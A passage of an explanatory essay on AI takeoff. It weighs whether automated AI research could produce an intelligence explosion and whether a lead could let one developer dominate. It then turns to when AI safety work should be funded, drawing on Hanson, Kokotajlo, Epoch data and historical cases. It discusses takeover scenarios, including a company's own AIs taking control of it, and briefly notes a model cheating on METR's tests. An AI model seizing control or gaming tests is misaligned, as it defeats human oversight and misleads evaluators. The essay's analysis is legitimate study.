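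Small changes in these inputs would change r a lot. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold a year for training small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, r is about 0.4 at the low end and about 2.1 at the high end. The estimates measure different things, so they don't all contradict one another, but their range allows for either a quick fizzle or an explosion.

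The studies also share much of their evidence. Davidson and Houlden note that both Forethought papers on the size of the loop draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates. Ho and Whitfill consider the data weak and the models flawed, and want experiments that measure the returns more directly. One problem is that economists designed the model for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. Automation could multiply research effort many times over within a few years, and nobody has tested the model under those conditions.

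Past growth in computing power may also make r look higher than it is. If computing power had stayed fixed, as the software-only model assumes, research on designs such as the transformer would have brought a smaller gain.

### What could hold automated research back?

AI systems that do research need computing power for experiments as well as for their own thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 to train its final models and the rest for experiments. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce explosive progress. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do this. Even so, small experiments would have understated the value of the transformer.

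Tasks that still need people are another constraint, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert emphasizes in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He accepts that AI models are becoming central to building their successors, but he expects enough friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four AI agents, and some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to try similar solutions, so each additional copy helps less.

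Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI does half the work 100 times faster, research as a whole only doubles in speed. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same factor, research becomes about nine times as fast, and at 99%, about 50 times.

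The same formula shows how steady automation could lead to a sharp acceleration. Automating the first half of the work speeds it up only modestly, because people still have to do the other half. The speed-up becomes far larger when AI takes over the last few tasks. Small speed-ups today are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do the whole job.

Lambert doubts that AI doing AI research will produce such a jump soon. An AI agent can keep adjusting a model to improve one score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together while balancing several goals. He remembers the excitement during his doctoral studies about methods for designing AI models automatically, known as AutoML, but AutoML never changed his job. He acknowledges that today's agents can do much more than those tools, so this example is a better argument against trusting hype than against automation.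 He also points out that people will decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, though he considers this a smaller obstacle.

AI may also improve some parts of an AI system much more than others. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the part that is limiting it.

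A spurt might also be limited to certain abilities. AI can practise mathematics and programming by trying many solutions and checking which ones work, while biology often requires slow or costly real-world experiments. AI research also has many quick tests, so AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at medicine or management. Hanson's argument that jumps in narrow fields average out would still apply, at least until the better algorithms helped in other fields.

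Training takes time as well. The largest training runs can last three months or more, although developers can improve a finished model in the meantime. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the time between generations of AI keeps shrinking, however large the improvements become. Progress could still be very fast if that time stayed fixed. If each generation took three months and was ten times as good as the last, AI would improve 10,000-fold in a year.

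### How strong is the loop today?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on its own use of AI. It reports that AI's share of the code it approves rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also estimates that the share of its research and development that its model Claude completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

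If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The true figure may be higher, because AI also helps people with the remaining work, or lower, if AI has mostly taken over work that was already quick.

Output per person is also hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Workers in a wider METR survey put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. People often misjudge such gains, and an experiment in early 2025 found that AI tools made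 experienced programmers slower.

In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, Marcus replies that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control, and that general intelligence will take new ideas. That is a fair criticism of the lines-of-code figures, but AI has also begun to help with research decisions. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers in 64% of a set of comparisons, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. The best models still fail at some difficult debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

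Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to judge whether the recent speed-up at Anthropic could sustain itself. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up with a fixed number of human researchers and fixed computing power. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a one-point gain takes about 15% more efficiency. When r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point leads to at least 15% more research effort.

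To roughly estimate the actual figure, they took Anthropic's fourfold productivity gain at face value. Anthropic's models gained 16 points on the index between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% a point, well below 15%. The true gain was probably smaller, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point.

But the conclusion depends heavily on r. If r is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the most recent points may have brought more than the earlier ones. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI agents writing code grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, and it probably would not have paid for this if the agents were not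 useful.

Chan and colleagues also think that AI has not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. Todd similarly judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. The evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research, but it is still unclear whether the loop can keep accelerating without more people and chips.

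Before most of this evidence existed, forecasters considered a large acceleration unlikely. In a survey METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, was 8%.

### Would all developers speed up together?

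Most estimates of r use data from a whole field, so a high value would show only that the field could accelerate. It would not show that one project would pull away from the others, which foom requires.

Several companies are now automating their research. OpenAI uses AI in practically every part of the company, and Google uses it in almost all work that involves writing code. This fits Hanson's objection that better software helps outsiders nearly as much as the team that made it, because when a company sells its best model, its rivals can use it for their own research.

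The model shows how much a developer might lose by working alone. Suppose four equal developers share all their results, r is 2, and the field's first doubling takes four months. If one of them could no longer learn from the other three, it would have only a quarter of the research to draw on, and its first doubling would take 16 months. But a developer that kept its own results secret would lose nothing as long as the others kept publishing, because it could still read their work. The acceleration could therefore become local if one developer stopped sharing before the rest did.

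*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 17 of its 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Anthropic's chart of its coding output marks the start of internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release, so the company's researchers had it first. Such a head start gives one developer a boost only until rivals have something similar.

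AI progress could accelerate across the field without secrecy or a self-sustaining software loop. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the cost of running an AI of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power for running AIs grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would multiply the amount of research AI can do by about 25 each year, while human research effort grows about 4%. If that continued until AI did as much research as people do, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

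MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that does AI research to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They assume that spending on computers keeps rising, and they accept that slow experiments would hold some fields back. To illustrate this pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The first test of an atomic bomb would then come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, instead of more than six years after it.

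## Would a jump let one developer dominate?

A developer that makes a large jump is ahead of its rivals for a while. To dominate the world, it would have to turn better AI into money, political control or military force before they caught up.

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would let one developer dominate. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* points out that the term covers only what the holder could do. A company might be too cautious or too ethical to use its advantage, or it might try and fail. In a passage Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, Bostrom predicts that unless projects collaborate extensively beforehand, one will probably gain this advantage and become a singleton, a single power that rules everything.

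### From better AI to power

*On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* describes an economic route to dominance and a military one. If AI can do most kinds of work, economic power will depend heavily on how much AI someone can run, much as it depends on labor today, so the economic route favors whoever has the most chips. The military route is through weapons such as advanced drone swarms or cyberattacks strong enough to decide a war.

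A developer would also need time to grow richer than the rest of the world combined. If it starts with 0.1% of the world's economic resources, it needs about ten doublings to match the rest of the world, even if the rest of the world doesn't grow. If its resources double every month, that takes ten months. To do it in seven weeks, it would have to double them every five days.

Dominance might need much less than half the world's resources, though. A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested treating half of world output as an upper limit, since anyone who controlled that much could probably win by military force alone. An AI that was very good at persuasion, or at finding weak points in institutions, might need far less. Kokotajlo imagines a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some skulduggery, rather than fighting a war against it. This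 would usually happen after the company's own AIs had taken control of the company.

### How long do leads last?

Leads at the frontier have been short. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days from March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models led in turn, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest, o1's, lasted 98 days.

Companies stay ahead for longer than these figures suggest, because they often overtake their own models. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led for 194 days between them, and its o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro held the record from June to November 2025. But a lead can mean little, because Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader. GPT-5.5 Pro is 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in one edition of the index and behind it in a later one.

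Another way to measure a lead is by how long others take to catch up. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were an average of four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Epoch counted an open model as caught up unless the closed one was significantly better. When it required the open model's score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers can't practise on.

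By Epoch AI's count, Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The lag in particular abilities is harder to judge. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivaled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). That doesn't show the model was equally good at hacking, and later Chinese models still seem weaker at it.

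### How rivals catch up

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, says the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. One company finds a better method and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. Reasoning models followed this pattern, with several laboratories producing their own within months of o1's release. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives an example from biology, where a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

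Rivals can also train their models on a stronger model's output, usually called distillation. Epoch's rough guess is that this cuts the computing power needed to reach broadly similar abilities several-fold. Distillation works less well for very small models and may improve benchmark scores more than general ability.

Epoch doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The leader can also learn from its rivals, especially if they publish their models.

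Much of this catching up depends on the leader selling or publishing its work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind now, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not draw on American companies' work. If that is right, American developers could roughly double their lead by keeping their best models and methods to themselves.

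Something like this may already be happening. In late 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that tighter chip controls and better defenses against distillation could widen Chinese models' lag from an estimated three to six months in September to nine months.

### Leads that outsiders cannot see

All of these figures come from models that developers have announced or released, so a company could be further ahead than they show. Buck and Anders report in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months. The ten months are counted from November 2023, when an early version called Q* already existed, but that version may have been much weaker than the finished model.

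Secrecy adds to a lead only if the leader holds its models back for longer than its rivals do. Adding the seven months that OpenAI kept GPT-4 hidden to the model's 352 days at the top overstates OpenAI's lead. The total, about a year and a half, runs from when OpenAI had a trained model to when Anthropic released one, and Anthropic must also have had Claude 3 Opus for some time before releasing it.

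Buck and Anders think competition has shortened these delays. Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview a month after its staff began using the model, although it did not release it generally at that point. Buck guesses that everything he could learn from working inside a leading company would help his safety work about as much as seeing two and a half months into the future.

He expects this to change if one company's AIs speed up its research enough for it to pull ahead. A company that felt safely ahead would be under less pressure to release its best model and could use it for research instead. Outsiders might then see a close race between public models while the real gap grew.

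### What is three months worth?

The value of a lead depends on how fast everyone is improving. If ability doubles at a steady rate,

ratio of abilities = 2^(length of lead / doubling time)

The table applies this to a three-month lead, counting each month as four weeks. The last column shows how long a lead lasts if the leader stays 1.7 times as capable as its rival, no matter how fast both improve.

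| Time for ability to double | Ratio, if the lead stays at three months | Length of lead, if the ratio stays at 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.7 | 12 weeks |
| One month | 8 | 3 weeks |
| Two weeks | 64 | 1.5 weeks |

The time horizon of the best models has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, a model three months ahead of a rival can do tasks that take a person nearly twice as long. If the horizon doubled every two weeks, the same lead might mean that the rival could do tasks that take a person one working day, while the leader could do tasks that take about three months of working days.

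So a company's lead in months today is a poor guide to how much a similar lead would matter during a much faster takeoff. This also makes it hard to say when a country is far enough ahead. Amodei has argued that democracies should keep as large a lead as possible so that they can slow down for safety. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

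### Could a gradual takeoff still produce a winner?

Christiano has said that the arrival of advanced AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted this comparison but still put the chance that one project could gain the power to take over the world at 30% or higher.

His argument starts with military history, where iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guesses that if the Germany of 1939 had gone back to 1910, it would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the whole world. If a 30-year lead was enough to conquer everyone during the industrial era, then a three-year lead might be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and a lead of about four months when it is 100 times faster. Technology companies quite often have leads that long.

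Hanson asked how one project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that it wouldn't need to, because a project that also uses everyone else's published ideas stays ahead as long as it has more secrets than anyone else. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo thought secrets would be much easier to keep within a company than within a whole economy. He also expected people to leak secrets at roughly the usual rate even if research became 100 times faster.

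The other projects could share their work with one another and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would in effect be a single project, which could gain the decisive advantage itself. But power spread across a broad coalition is much less worrying than power held by one company.

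Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in his argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 new ideas a year, mostly from public research, so the leader is a year ahead. If AI then speeds up public research tenfold, the rival gains 100 ideas in about five weeks, and the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead. So when most progress is public, leads get shorter as progress speeds up, as in the last column of the table.

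The lead, measured in time, would stay the same if every project kept all its ideas secret. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart. Kokotajlo still thinks one company could gain a decisive advantage if it was doing about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Some parts of catching up, such as building data centers, may not speed up as much as research does, which would also help the leader.

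Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this could take less and less time as progress accelerated. He found it much less plausible that a company could pull that far ahead. During the Industrial Revolution, a handful of technologically advanced countries took over much of the world, but they kept one another in check.

### The American nuclear monopoly

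The best historical test of whether a jump lets one developer dominate is probably 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Their energy per weight was thousands of years ahead of trend, and the United States already had the world's strongest economy.

American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and Japan announced its surrender within days. Japan was already losing the war, and historians still disagree about how much the bombs contributed to its decision. Over the next four years, the American nuclear monopoly probably helped discourage a Soviet attack on western Europe.

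The atomic bomb did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and the Western powers responded by flying in supplies.

One reason is that the United States had only about nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. It would have had to get them past Soviet defenses while a large Soviet army stood in the middle of Europe. Few Americans wanted to start another war. It is therefore hard to tell whether the United States lacked a decisive advantage or had something close to one and chose not to use it.

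The American nuclear monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb closely based on the American plutonium design. Spies inside the Manhattan Project had supplied details of the design, and Hiroshima had shown that an atomic bomb could work. Even so, the Soviet test came four years after the first American one, because the Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants.

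If catching up became 10 to 100 times faster along with everything else, a four-year monopoly would shrink to between two weeks and five months. A thief might copy an AI even faster, because a trained model is a set of files, while the Soviet spies brought home only plans. The thief would still need enough chips to run it. But an AI, unlike a bomb, can help build a better version of itself, so a developer might use a short lead to gain a longer one.

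The case counts against the idea that a large enough jump automatically brings dominance. But it is only one case, and another government might have used the same monopoly very differently.

### Giant firms or narrow services?

One developer could also dominate without a jump if a few broad AI systems beat the many narrow services that Drexler imagines. Different services would interpret what people want, suggest plans, and build, test or monitor new systems. The service that learns how to do a job would be separate from the one that does it. AI could still speed up AI research without any single system needing to improve itself. By the time anyone could easily build a self-improving agent, the world would already have most of what such an agent could offer.

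*How Lumpy AI Services?* collects the objections. Peter McCluskey, who was partly persuaded, worries that delays could tempt someone to use a unified agent. In a project to cure cancer, for example, dividing the work into narrow tasks and checking that each was safe might delay the cure by hours or months. Rohin Shah expects services to come first but unified agents to overtake them, because in fields such as computer vision, training one system to do the whole job has worked better than designing the parts separately. Another critic argues that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and that weak ones are hard to combine into anything competitive.

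Hanson compares the fear of giant AI firms to the failed prediction, which he traces to Marx and Engels, that a few giant firms would dominate. He draws on research into when companies make things themselves and when they buy them from others. Companies tend to keep work in-house when it requires close coordination with their main decisions or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms are usually more efficient. Hanson thinks people who fear giant AI firms should first deal with policies that favor large firms, such as taxes on trade between firms but not within them.

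The comparison has limits. Large firms are held back partly because their managers have limited attention and their employees have interests of their own, but thousands of copies of one AI might coordinate much better than thousands of employees.

So far, Drexler's critics look closer to right about the breadth of AI systems, since today's leading models can write, program and do mathematics. But several companies sell such models. In Epoch's data from mid-2026, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level, and those from Google and Meta were about six points behind, a gap of five to six months at the recent pace of progress. If Epoch is right about the importance of computing power, the number of competitors may depend more on how many companies can afford the chips than on how broad the systems are.

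## What is gained by waiting until the systems exist?

A funder who pays for AI safety research today can't spend the same money later, when researchers will know more about the systems they have to control. So the chance of a dangerous jump doesn't justify early work unless that work achieves more now than the same money or effort would achieve later.

### Hanson's case for waiting

One of Hanson's reasons to wait is that savings grow. At a return of 5% a year above inflation, $1 million becomes about $4.3 million after 30 years and more than $130 million after a century.

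His other main reason is that control depends on details. In *Foom Update*, he points out that people in the year 1000 could have done little useful thinking about how to control cars or international courts. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later version of the argument, in which people in 1500 try to plan for the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century.

Hanson accepts that engineers often study failures that never happen. The designers of a nuclear power plant consider what would happen if a pipe burst, a strut broke, or both at once, but they are working from a particular design. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that people almost never analyze failures this way for systems they can describe only in abstract terms.

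He also worries that if people hear for decades that dangerous AI is about to arrive, they may ignore the warning when it is correct. Similarly, enthusiasts have been saying for fifty years that the time has come to colonise space, so the public may not believe them when it finally does.

Hanson would still have a small group, perhaps ten people and at most about a hundred, think about the general kinds of problem that might arise and tell everyone else when to start work. Except in the case of foom, most of the work would begin once real systems went wrong in ways people could examine.

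### How long is the wait?

In the same interview, Hanson said human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He based this mainly on asking experienced researchers how far their own specialties had come in twenty years. He put less trust in surveys that ask for a date, because the answers depend on how the question is worded. Researchers gave much later dates for most people losing their jobs than for computers being able to do nearly everything.

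Lumpier progress raises the risk that AI arrives surprisingly early, even if the average wait stays the same. Suppose the average is 200 years. If AI arrives in a single lump that is equally likely in any year, there is a 0.5% chance of it arriving next year and a 14% chance within thirty years. If it needs thousands of small advances, it might take 180 to 220 years, and the chance of it arriving within thirty years is close to zero.

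Hanson predicted in The Blaze that AGI probably wouldn't arrive until 2150. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he had read about impressive AI demonstrations, wrongly concluded that machines would soon outthink people, and left for Silicon Valley. He says similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950.

Many forecasters now expect a much shorter wait. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, noted that the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus was 2040. By July 2026 it was October 2032. Kokotajlo has given a 28% chance that AI will transform the world before 2029, a 35% chance that it will do so from 2029 through 2032, and a 24% chance of 2037 or later. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* covers evidence for and against a short wait, including the rapid growth of AI revenue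 and AI's continuing difficulty with running a business.

If the wait is six years instead of a century, savings at 5% grow by only a third, so the financial reason to wait almost disappears. The comparison with 1500 also becomes weaker, because nobody then had a deadline like the one predicted for AI. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that people in 1500 could not have planned for modern organisations, but it expects the critical moment for AI within a decade or two, and a system so capable that losing control of it would probably kill everyone.

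For some problems, the systems already exist. Researchers can study how GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests, for example, and by Hanson's own standard this work isn't early. His argument now applies mainly to systems that would be very different from today's.

Even so, people who wait for the first relevant systems before studying how to control more capable ones may have little time to do so. *My AI Opinions* (2026) gives a 25% chance that less than a year will pass between AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI that is obviously smarter than the greatest human experts in 90% of fields. It gives a 50% chance that the gap will be less than four years.

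### What money can't buy at the last minute

Hanson thinks that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources devoted to it, not on how long people work on it. If so, a large effort at the end can replace a small one that starts early. Some of his readers disagreed because research often has steps that people must take in order, so fifty physicists as good as Einstein would not have discovered general relativity fifty times as fast.

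One reader guessed that a software project's output is proportional to its duration times the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that rule, ten people working for ten years produce five times as much as a hundred people working for one year, although both teams put in a hundred person-years. Research that splits easily into separate parts would lose much less from a late start.

Toby Ord examined which kinds of work are best done early. He called the main problem with starting early "nearsightedness". Distant threats are hard to see clearly, so researchers may study the wrong danger or solve a problem that others would have solved anyway with better tools. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades ahead would be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

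But Ord argued that other kinds of work are worth more if they come early. It is easier to change the direction of a field before thousands of people have built careers in it. People who train sooner can use their skills for longer. An hour spent recruiting people early might lead to a hundred hours of work later, some of it on further recruitment. He was less sure about the need to do research in sequence, since the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

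Ord therefore agreed with Hanson about much of the detailed research, but not about building a field. Hanson thinks it would have been absurd for people in the year 1000 to found a field to study nuclear war, and says people should start building a field roughly as long before they need it as it takes to build. If human-level AI is a century away, it would be too early to start, but if it is six years away, a student who begins a doctorate today may finish only just in time.

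Saving money doesn't solve this problem, because a funder can't save up researchers. If money is plentiful later but trained researchers are scarce, the extra savings may achieve little. Having researchers work on something else in the meantime doesn't increase the number available later.

### How much should go to early work?

In a simple model, a funder with a fixed budget spends a share x of it now and saves the rest. Later work is ten times as effective, because the savings have grown and researchers know more. But with probability p, a jump comes first, and only the early work counts.

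The answer depends on how quickly the benefits of extra work shrink. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that when we have very little idea how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done. Each doubling then adds the same amount to the chance of success, so going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The funder should choose x to maximise

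p × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(x + 10(1 − x))

The first term covers the case where the jump comes first. The second covers the other case, where the early work still counts but each dollar spent later does ten times as much. The best choice is x = 10p/9, so with a 10% chance of a jump the funder should spend about 11% of the budget now. More generally, if later work is k times as effective, the best share to spend now is p × k/(k − 1), up to a limit of 100%.

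| Chance that a jump comes first | Later work 10 times as effective | Twice as effective | 1.25 times as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 6% | 10% | 25% |
| 10% | 11% | 20% | 50% |
| 25% | 28% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 56% | 100% | 100% |

If later work is much more effective than work done now, the share of the budget to spend now is close to the probability of the jump. That share is almost the same whether later work is ten or a hundred times as effective. If waiting brings only a small advantage, as it might if AGI is a few years away, even a small chance of a jump justifies spending a large part of the budget now.

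The result would be very different without diminishing returns. If each dollar spent on early work helped as much as the last, and later work were ten times as effective, the funder should save all the money for later unless the chance of a jump was above 90%.

Splitting the budget somewhat wrongly between early and later work isn't disastrous. If the chance of a jump is 10% and later work is ten times as effective, spending half the budget now would be as bad as losing about a quarter of the whole budget, and spending only 1% now would be as bad as losing about 14%.

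The formula also assumes that nobody has done any early work, which matters because the first small effort is extremely valuable on a logarithmic scale. If others have already done work equal to 5% of the budget, the best share to spend now falls from 11% to about 7%, and if they have done 12.5%, it falls to zero. So a funder has to consider how much early work exists as well as how likely a jump is.

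The rule is close to the one Hanson gives in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, that budgets should match the odds. He told AI Impacts that he would also allow an adjustment for extreme consequences. If work on the jump scenario mattered three times as much as work on gradual progress, a 10% chance would count like a 25% chance, and the best share would rise from 11% to 28%. But Hanson would keep such adjustments tentative, because people can't judge how extreme a scenario is until they have explored it.

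Much of the disagreement is therefore about the probability. It is also about which resources to divide. Hanson mainly objected to how futurists divided their attention, not to the number of AI safety researchers, which was tiny by world standards.

### What fuller models add

Cotton-Barratt compares safety work for AI that arrives soon, within twenty years of 2015, with work for AI that arrives in the fifty years after that. He calls these problems S and L. His first model gives the relative value of a little extra work on each:

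value of S / value of L = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the chance of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work people will have done on it by the time they need a solution. The last ratio favors early arrival because only people working now can help with the earlier problem, while many people will have time to work on the later one.

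He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, so extra work on early AI was about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on later AI, although early AI was much less likely. His second model assumes that work done now attracts more work later. With the median estimates, it makes work on later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. He expects the truth to lie between the two results.

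The researchers' estimates varied widely, though, from 1.4 to 30 for the last ratio in the first model. Using the lowest or highest estimates throughout changes the 3.3 to about 0.12 or 153. Cotton-Barratt suggests that people may also avoid work on early AI because it is likely to look foolish afterwards. If someone prepares for an event with a 1% chance, the effort will seem wasted 99 times out of 100.

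Cook and Corlouer built a more detailed model of a funder who controls all the money for AI safety. The funder can buy research or influence over AI developers, and unspent money earns a return. Both kinds of spending add to preparedness, S, which determines the chance of a good outcome if AGI arrives:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness needed for an even chance, and l sets how sharply the chance rises around that point. On this S-shaped curve, unlike the logarithmic one, extra preparation helps very little at first, then much more, then less again.

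The table shows what share of its money the funder should spend each year, on average, from 2022 to 2030. Where Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for the same case, it shows both.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–6.5% |

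Funders were spending 1–3% a year. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best plan raised the model's measure of success by 39% in the most favorable case, but by less than 2% when the problem was hard and AGI was likely to come late. In that case, the funder does better to save until it has enough money for extra spending to make a large difference.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, expecting a warning made it worthwhile to spend more beforehand rather than save. The warning was a "fire alarm", a period shortly before AGI when the funder knows the date and can make a last effort. It greatly improved the chance of success. One possible reason for spending more beforehand is that the funder could spend only 10–20% of its money during the alarm, which helps most if earlier work has already brought it close to the steep part of the curve.

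These numbers are illustrations more than measurements. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each of his estimates, but sometimes no more than that. The model also leaves out most safety research that the funder doesn't pay for, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness.

Another risk of waiting is that the money may disappear. Sam Bankman-Fried held more than half of the wealth they counted among donors in the effective altruism movement, a major source of money for AI safety. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published.

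### Szilard's secret

Leo Szilard is a rare example of someone who tried to control a dangerous technology before it existed. After he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he applied for patents on it and looked for a way to keep them secret. The British War Office saw no need for secrecy, but in 1936 the Admiralty agreed to take one of the patents and keep it hidden.

Szilard did not yet know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and he spent years on candidates that failed, including beryllium and indium. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that there was no longer any point in keeping the patent secret. Within weeks he heard that German chemists had split uranium, and he sent a telegram asking the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

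The secret patent seems to have achieved very little. Once physicists knew about fission, many thought of a chain reaction themselves. But Szilard's early thinking prepared him to act. By early February 1939 he was asking Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris not to publish results that could help someone build a bomb. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway, and in April it reported that each fission released more than enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. That month, German physicists alerted their government to the military possibilities.

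Szilard had more success in 1940, when he helped persuade Enrico Fermi to withhold measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German researchers later tested graphite that was probably impure and got a discouraging result. Their programme relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Withholding the measurements may have contributed to this choice, though historians disagree about how much it mattered.

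Secrecy about fission research also drew attention to it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on the subject, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

The case partly supports Hanson. Szilard's most useful secret was a measurement of a particular material, and nobody could have known in 1933 that it would be important. But he was ready to protect it largely because he had been worrying about the problem for years. By the time he knew enough to ask for secrecy in 1939, he had to persuade rivals who were already close to publishing.

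### Asilomar

Unlike Szilard, the biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 were trying to control a technology that already existed. Researchers had learned to join DNA from different organisms in 1972 and got bacteria to copy the combined DNA in 1973. Some feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics.

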